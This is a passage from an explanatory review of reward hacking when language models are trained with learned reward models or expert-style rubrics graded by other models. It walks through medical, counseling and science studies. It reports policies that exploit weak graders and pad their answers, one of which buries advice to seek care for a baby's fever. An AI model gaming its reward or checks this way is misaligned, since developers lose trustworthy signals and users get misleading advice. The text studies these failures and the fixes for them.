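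MindEval also leaves out conversations about imminent self-harm and other emergencies, so a policy could score higher on it and still handle a crisis badly. Its simulated patients tend to accept suggestions more readily than real people do.

Outsiders cannot repeat the counseling experiment because the conversations, annotations and reward model are private. The paper doesn't report how many psychologists took part, how often they agreed or how their annotations were converted into preferences. The story experiment is easier to check because its prompts and reward model are public. It showed the same rise and fall, so a peculiarity of the private data is unlikely to have caused the hacking.

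The team also has a stake in the result, because three of its members helped create MindEval and their employer, Sword Health, uses the benchmark in its marketing. The company's *Beyond Prompting* (2026) cites MindEval while promoting its mental health model, and reports that licensed psychologists reviewed 360 conversations to compare that model with a general-purpose one. A similar comparison of the policies trained with and without Dynalize would be the most useful missing test. It could show whether psychologists prefer the replies that the penalties produced, or whether only a language model rates them higher.

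## Expert criteria written as checklists and graded by a model

Dynalize added written penalties to a learned reward model. Many developers now skip the learned model and instead list what a good answer to each prompt should contain. A general language model checks answers against the list, and its score is the reward. Experts then write criteria instead of making thousands of judgments, although language models often write the criteria too.

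### Scoring an answer about bicarbonate

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to medicine and science. One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents. According to the reference answer, correcting the acidity that quickly could harm him, so doctors should start with about 150.

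The rubric for this question has seven criteria. In training, an essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The reward is

reward = weight of the criteria the answer meets / weight of all the criteria

The table applies four of the seven criteria to three invented replies. Reply A just recommends 150 mEq. Reply B calculates 780 mEq, notes that the acidosis is severe and recommends the full amount. Reply C calculates 780 mEq, recommends starting with 150 mEq and explains why.

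| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Reply C correctly scores highest. But reply B, which could harm the patient, outscores reply A, which has the right dose, because B's points for the calculation make up for its dangerous recommendation.

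Gunjal and colleagues also gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. The grader can then give an answer a low rating for a dangerous dose alone, but the rating no longer shows which criteria the answer failed. This version performed best overall.

### Who writes the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write the medical criteria and o3-mini the scientific ones, both working from reference answers that stood in for expert guidance. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Compared with training on ratings that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric, the best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

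A further experiment on HealthBench compared different authors of the criteria.

| Reward | Author of the criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | – | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | – | 31.7% |
| Rubric | Model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric | Model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric | Physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answer and the rubric each added about eight points on their own, and 12 together. Criteria written by physicians worked no better than criteria written by a model that had a reference answer. Experts' knowledge may therefore matter more than whether they write the criteria. But HealthBench also grades with checklists, so part of the gain could be skill at satisfying checklists.

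Other comparisons are less favorable to model-written criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics missed much of the fine clinical detail in physicians' rubrics. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap with expert rubrics by having a model draft several rubrics and revise the best one based on how often sample answers passed each criterion. The resulting scores agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% better than scores from the best earlier automatic method.

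Experts can also supply criteria indirectly. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite questions from a public dataset as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the user's intent, and checked the grading model against expert labels before training. This took far less expert time than the 30,000 samples behind the counseling reward model, but judging a search query is a much narrower task.

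### How often the grader is wrong

A policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in medicine and science, using about 12,500 and 19,800 training prompts respectively. The criteria came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge, checking the same answers against the same criteria.

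Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two members reject doesn't count, so the measure is conservative.

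| Field | Grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the panel judged nearly two-thirds of the weak grader's new credits to be wrong by the end of training. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this error rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

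The rate could rise without hacking, because once a policy has learned the easy criteria, more of the new credits will be borderline cases, where graders make the most mistakes. But the rate did not rise with the strong grader, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

HealthBench scores showed the same difference. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score climbed to 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

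The panel is also an imperfect standard. The researchers compared all the graders with medical and science experts, using a score that gives equal weight to criteria the experts marked as met and those they marked as unmet. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong grader 80, and the weak grader 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A gap of only four to six points on a fixed test therefore accompanied a large difference in training.

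The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- They gave full credit for part of a requirement, such as one of two conditions.
- They credited a claim or reason that the answer only implied. In the bicarbonate example, this would mean crediting reply A with an explanation because it recommends a small dose.
- They accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

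The strong grader made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the criteria require. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the grader's own scores did not reveal the peak.

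### When the criteria omit what matters

Even a perfect grader will reward a bad answer if the rubric doesn't cover the answer's flaws. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

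| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something in the answer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

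The judges' instructions probably exaggerated the reversal, because they required counting false claims and rating a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No doctor compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on RubricHub's medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care.

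The researchers attribute this problem to adding up points. Before any training, they edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. In the bicarbonate example, grouping the first three criteria would lower reply B's reward from 0.43 to 0.10 and leave reply C's at 0.90. Reply A would get nothing despite its correct dose. In training, grouping raised the score for sound decisions from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to the untrained model's caution, since its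 answers failed most of the detailed requirements.

The reversal in medicine did not recur in writing, where two language models that saw no rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on summed points. This is weak evidence of better writing, because such judges can strongly favor machine prose.

### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) argues that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit because it rewards the same criteria at every step. Many criteria also recur across prompts. If "well-organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy can earn points on nearly all of them by opening with a tidy bulleted summary.

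Rubric dropout ignores a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria when computing the reward, choosing new ones at every step. The same criteria are ignored for all answers to a prompt, so their rewards are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

The researchers again used RubricHub's criteria and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, scored answers to HealthBench's hardest questions and to ResearchQA, a benchmark made up of research questions. The table shows its scores for policies with 8 billion parameters.

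| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout differed much less than later scores, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. It is most useful to developers who can't afford to look for the peak with the reference judge, which costs 20 times as much as the grader.

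The gain in medicine may be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, and the two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1. The run without dropout averaged 23.2. The two dropout runs differed by 3.1 points, which is more than the two-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

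Dropping more criteria did not always improve results. In medicine, 60% dropout scored slightly lower than no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered all aspects of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's answers scored lower still.

Near-duplicate criteria also make dropout less effective. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes the requirement only one time in eight. So Yang and colleagues tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised scores further in all six of their main comparisons. In the repeated setting, though, ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

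Dropout can't fix a rubric that lacks a criterion, because every selection from that rubric lacks it too. Dropout can also temporarily remove the most important criterion. In the bicarbonate example, dropping the dose criterion would raise reply B's reward to 0.65 and lower reply A's to zero. Yang and colleagues suggest protecting essential criteria from dropout but did not test this.

### Written criteria or learned preferences?

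A checklist's main advantage is that people can read it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers collapses all the criteria into one comparison, whereas a rubric score shows which criteria an answer met. Developers can also test how the grader gives credit for a single criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes removing the evidence a criterion requires and checking whether the grader still gives credit.

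Checklists are also easy to amend. If a policy starts to pad its answers, a developer can immediately add a criterion against padding, much as Dynalize adds penalties. Correcting a learned reward model requires new preference pairs and retraining, and in the counseling experiment those steps did not prevent hacking. A checklist would also make the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers explicit, because someone has to decide whether to include a criterion about disclaimers.

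The case for learned preferences is that experts may recognize quality they can't describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how fully written criteria can capture people's preferences. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, with records of real choices such as votes, acceptances and prizes, and compared how well two kinds of model predicted those choices. One kind used only scores on programmed checks and written criteria, while the other also learned directly from the texts.

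The checks and criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that a model could predict in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, though some tasks fell below that. In humor, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61–85%. So even in fiction, most of the predictable preference could be put into words, but a checklist would miss a substantial part.

It may be possible to put that missing part into words. Language models proposed the criteria, and although Spangher and colleagues estimated the value of criteria the models had missed, an experienced editor might name some that no model would think of. The researchers do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They also found that the choices of editors and prize judges were easier to capture in criteria than popular votes were. A developer who has hired experts may therefore lose less by using a checklist than one who learns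 from the public.

Predicting choices between existing texts is also easier than providing a reward that a policy can't exploit. LitBench's reward model predicted readers' choices well, but a policy learned to exploit it. If nobody can say what a reward model has learned beyond the written criteria, it is hard to check whether its scores reflect taste or superficial features of the text.

None of these studies trained one policy on experts' preference pairs and another on criteria from the same experts, which would be the most direct comparison. Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, rewarding both for correctly predicting people's choices. Li and colleagues learned their criteria from expert prose.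 Both methods produce readable criteria, so developers can inspect what the model learned from the data, but the criteria still omit any preference that the rubric writer cannot express.
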